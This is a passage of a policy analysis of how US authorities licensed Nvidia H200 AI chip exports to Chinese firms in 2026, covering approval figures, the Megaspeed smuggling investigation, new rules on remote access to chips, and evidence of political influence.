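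The dates weaken his criticism. The Pentagon had listed Tencent in January 2025, well before the approvals. It added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026, soon withdrew them and did not list them again until June. BIS had approved their chips by May, so only Tencent's 150,000 chips, about 17% of the total, clearly went to a company on the list at the time. The list also does not itself ban exports. Its legal effect is mainly on the Pentagon's own purchasing. Still, the government already had reason to suspect the other three, since the Pentagon had briefly listed them in February.

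The 26% figure is not a normal approval rate, because the remaining 2.5 million chips include any that BIS refused, any it had not yet decided on and any that companies gave up on. Alibaba accounts for 875,000 of those chips. Sellers could also have asked for more than they expected to get.

Reuters reported in May that each approved customer could buy up to 75,000 H200s, according to Business Standard's *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to Chinese firms*. Alibaba received exactly 75,000 chips, which suggests that BIS limited how many each buyer could have. Tencent received twice as many, perhaps because BIS counted a subsidiary separately or because some of the chips were AMD's. The committee's document did not list which chips each company had applied for.

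These limits are evidence that Nvidia did not get everything it wanted. But 879,868 chips is far more than the handful officials seemed to expect in December, and the figure covers only the first five months.

Nvidia's applications also named two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast calls fake companies set up for smuggling. New York Times reporters found empty offices at the intermediaries' addresses and ownership links to firms under US sanctions. Teter said Chinese customers had asked Nvidia to use the two intermediaries. It is unclear whether BIS approved any sale through either one, and Mast raised that only as a possibility.

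When the committee asked about the two intermediaries, Teter questioned whether diverting chips within China mattered. The January rule depends on the answer, because BIS approves a particular buyer and bars military use. Checking that buyer achieves little if it can pass its chips to anyone in China. Reuters found that a Chinese university with close ties to the armed forces had bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on the Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). The report did not establish whether those chips had entered China under a licence.

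### Approvals and deliveries

By mid-May 2026 Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but none had received any, three people told Reuters. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler included Hong Kong in this, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

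Deliveries then increased. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue, according to Business Today. At $25,000 each, that would be 96,000 chips, about 11% of the number approved by May. If customs valued the chips at their sale price, the 25% tariff would have brought the government about $600 million, compared with $9 million for a 15% share of H20 sales.

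In November Nvidia told investors that it had stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those already approved. The company repeated this statement when the committee released the records, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). By then the scandal over Huang had made any sale to China politically damaging.

China's government probably contributed more to the slow start than American officials did. Soon after Trump's December announcement, Chinese regulators asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and considered making imports depend on purchases of domestic chips. A source told Reuters in May that Chinese buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Lutnick told a Senate hearing that China had not let its companies buy the chips because it wanted them to invest in domestic industry. Nvidia also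 blamed Chinese restrictions for not selling everything its licences allowed.

Washington contributed as well. One source said that changes on the American side had helped to trigger Beijing's guidance, but did not know which changes. Washington also required buyers to prove that they had adequate security procedures and Nvidia to certify its American stock.

BIS approved many more H200s than China received, so low deliveries are poor evidence that American licensing was cautious. Delivery figures are a better guide to the policy's effect on China's AI industry, because the approvals overstate how much computing power China gained.

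There is also little information about where the delivered chips went. Meeks said Teter was not aware of Nvidia checking any H200s after shipment. Lawmakers struggled to find out who was responsible for compliance. ABC News' *Nvidia general counsel faces questions from lawmakers about export controls* (2026) reported that Huang had repeatedly told them it was Teter. Teter then said it was not really him, according to Meeks in The Standard's *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang in interview, US lawmakers say* (2026).

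### The Megaspeed investigation

The Megaspeed case concerns chips that left the United States without a China licence, and is the clearest example of Nvidia contacting officials about enforcement. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, began in 2023 as a spin-off of a Chinese gaming business. It had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*, which cites Bloomberg. American officials suspect that some of it went to China. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls and that Alice Huang, the former executive at the centre of the scandal, left in August 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

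The Commerce and Justice departments published a short history of the investigation in November 2026, which Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) summarises. Other accounts do not fit it easily:

| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | US authorities begin investigating | Qazinform |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed | Qazinform |
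| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list | Qazinform |
| Late summer 2025 | Teter contacts Kessler, then the investigators | Freedom Bunker |
| October 2025 | Teter orders a block on sales, by his own account | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| November 2025 | Megaspeed imports at least 17,544 advanced Nvidia processors, worth about $787 million | Freedom Bunker |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS puts Megaspeed on the Entity List | The Korea Times |

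Nvidia says it cut off all sales and shipments in June 2025, which leaves it unclear why Teter needed to order a block in October. The June measure may have stopped only Nvidia's direct sales. Teter said that Nvidia may not have told the server makers that distribute its chips in South-East Asia about the block, which could explain how the November shipment got through. Huang testified that he learned of the "no sell" listing only afterwards and did not know the reason for it, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Nvidia understated its Megaspeed sales to the government by about 50,000 chips.

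Teter contacted the investigators after a meeting between Jensen Huang, Alice Huang, two senior Nvidia executives and a Megaspeed lawyer. They discussed a Singapore government investigation of Alice Huang. Teter understood that the executives wanted him to find out what was happening. He spoke to Alice Huang and the lawyer, and shortly afterwards to Kessler, who directed him to BIS's enforcement staff. The staff told him it would be "highly unusual" to give him information about an open case.

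The Justice Department took over the case soon afterwards. According to The Wall Street Journal, some of its officials feared that Kessler's dealings with the company had compromised the case. Commerce says Kessler never ordered anyone to share information with Nvidia. Nvidia says it was offering information and trying to help stop illegal shipments, and that Teter did not know about Huang's affair. When the committee asked Teter whether Huang had wanted him to intervene as a favour to Alice Huang, he said one "must consider the possibility". Huang testified that Alice Huang had never lobbied him on export controls and that site visits had found no evidence of smuggling.

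The head of an agency rarely helps a company under scrutiny in an investigation to contact the people running it. Such help is good evidence of access, but there is no public evidence that Nvidia learned anything or that investigators dropped a line of inquiry, and the criminal case continued.

The long wait before BIS blacklisted Megaspeed is more ambiguous. Senator Pete Ricketts demanded an explanation, and House Democrats opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence over the case. But BIS added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and November 2026, and it held off listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. The administration had reached a trade truce with China in the autumn of 2025. The delay could therefore have been part of a general freeze unrelated to Nvidia.

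### The November rules on rented chips

The January rule did not deal with Chinese companies renting American chips. To buy an H200, a Chinese company needed a licence and had to wait for the chips to be tested and taxed, but it could often rent more advanced Blackwells in a foreign company's data centre without a licence.

On 3 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers under new contracts. Nvidia's staff gave the instruction verbally, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026), and the company has not confirmed it.

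BIS released a much stricter rule on 16 November that took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That is roughly the power of 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Under Nvidia's reported limit, a data centre with 100,000 chips could have rented nearly half of them to Chinese customers.

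Suppliers cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work among linked data centres, because BIS counts them together. The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, it needs permission to continue, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already do so must obtain a licence within 90 days or face restrictions on future exports. A supplier must check who owns the data centre's customers, and if the operator refuses to provide this information, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

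The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that chips going to the United Arab Emirates need licences too, unless only preapproved companies take part. Applications for the data centres get case-by-case review, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). BIS could therefore approve Chinese rentals as generously as it approved H200 purchases.

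One of the six companies that BIS put on the Entity List with Megaspeed on 23 November was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. Alibaba called this a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. BIS had approved 75,000 chips for Alibaba only months before, which raises the question of what it knew about the company in the spring. The two decisions don't necessarily conflict, since a government can trust a parent company with a supervised sale and distrust a subsidiary.

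McGuire argued that blacklisting Megaspeed would have almost no effect because BIS had left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends American controls to more foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports, however, that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that Megaspeed's applications now face a presumption of denial. That seems right for the most important chips, though less capable ones may still get through.

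The scandal may have affected when BIS released the remote-access rule, but officials must have settled most of its content earlier. The rule came out four days after Huang resigned on 12 November, too soon for officials to have written a rule of that length, and The National Law Review calls it "long-awaited". The Entity List decision is easier to connect to the scandal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly on 13 November that Megaspeed was not on the list, and BIS added it ten days later.

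Nvidia had its closest contacts at Commerce, and it lost when other parts of the government took the lead, as they did on the Blackwell sales in October 2025 and again on the remote-access rule.

The November measures left the H200 policy in place. BIS kept case-by-case review for direct sales to China, but Nvidia stopped the shipments. The January rule would still allow them to resume if Nvidia wanted to and Beijing agreed.

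### The Huawei and SMIC records of 2021

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had published licensing data once before in a similar dispute. In October 2021 it voted to grant a request by Michael McCaul, then its senior Republican, to release records on two blacklisted Chinese companies, Huawei and China's largest chipmaker, SMIC. The data covered 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021, according to Asia Times' *Huawei, SMIC suppliers net billions in US tech licenses* (2021).

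| | Huawei's suppliers | SMIC's suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licences approved | 113 | 188 |
| Value | $61 billion | Nearly $42 billion |
| Share of applications approved | 69% | More than 90% |
| Licences for non-sensitive goods | 80 | 121 |

Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* reported the total of almost $103 billion, which angered opponents of trade with China. Marco Rubio, then a senator, said President Biden needed to explain it. But the period covered by the total began while Trump was still president, and Biden's officials were continuing a policy that Trump's officials had developed.

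Of the 301 licences, 201 covered goods that needed a licence only because the buyer was on the blacklist, according to Deccan Herald's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for US goods*. Commerce said companies use only about half of all licences and called the release an "arbitrary snapshot" that risked politicising the process.

Commerce's warning also applies to the 2026 figures, which cover five months and count approvals, not deliveries. But the 2026 release is stronger evidence, because it includes only chips that BIS considered sensitive enough to control for their own sake, and because it lists both what particular companies requested and what BIS approved. The records show that BIS cut Alibaba's request but not Tencent's.

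McCaul's request embarrassed a president of the other party, whereas Mast released the 2026 data under a president of his own party, so partisan advantage is a less likely motive for Mast. The release did, however, help his case for the AI OVERWATCH Act.

### How far the records show political influence

The strongest direct evidence of political influence concerns the decision to allow sales. Trump announced the policy, negotiated the government's share with Huang and left BIS to write a rule to match. The president is normally the last to consider a disputed application, but the departments reviewed H200 applications after he had made his decision public. They could still recommend against a particular buyer, but objecting to all H200 sales would have meant opposing the president.

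This does not establish why he made that decision. KPBS reported that Huang denied Nvidia's ballroom gift was connected to it. The approvals do not show which motive he had, because BIS would have approved chips under any of the possible ones.

The evidence on how far Nvidia shaped the licences is weaker. The limit on Alibaba suggests that officials resisted some of the pressure, though the speed of the first approvals suggests they gave way to some. The approval totals do not show what Defense, State and Energy recommended. If all three supported the 21 approved applications, Commerce could fairly say that it had followed the normal process once the president had set the policy. If Defense objected to the Tencent application and was overruled, even though Tencent was on the department's own list, the approval would look much more like a political decision.

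Congress could settle much of this without learning anyone's motives. The committee can request the departments' recommendations and each draft of the H200 conditions under ECRA, as it did with the licence data. Members could then compare the Chinese companies' edits with the conditions BIS finally imposed.
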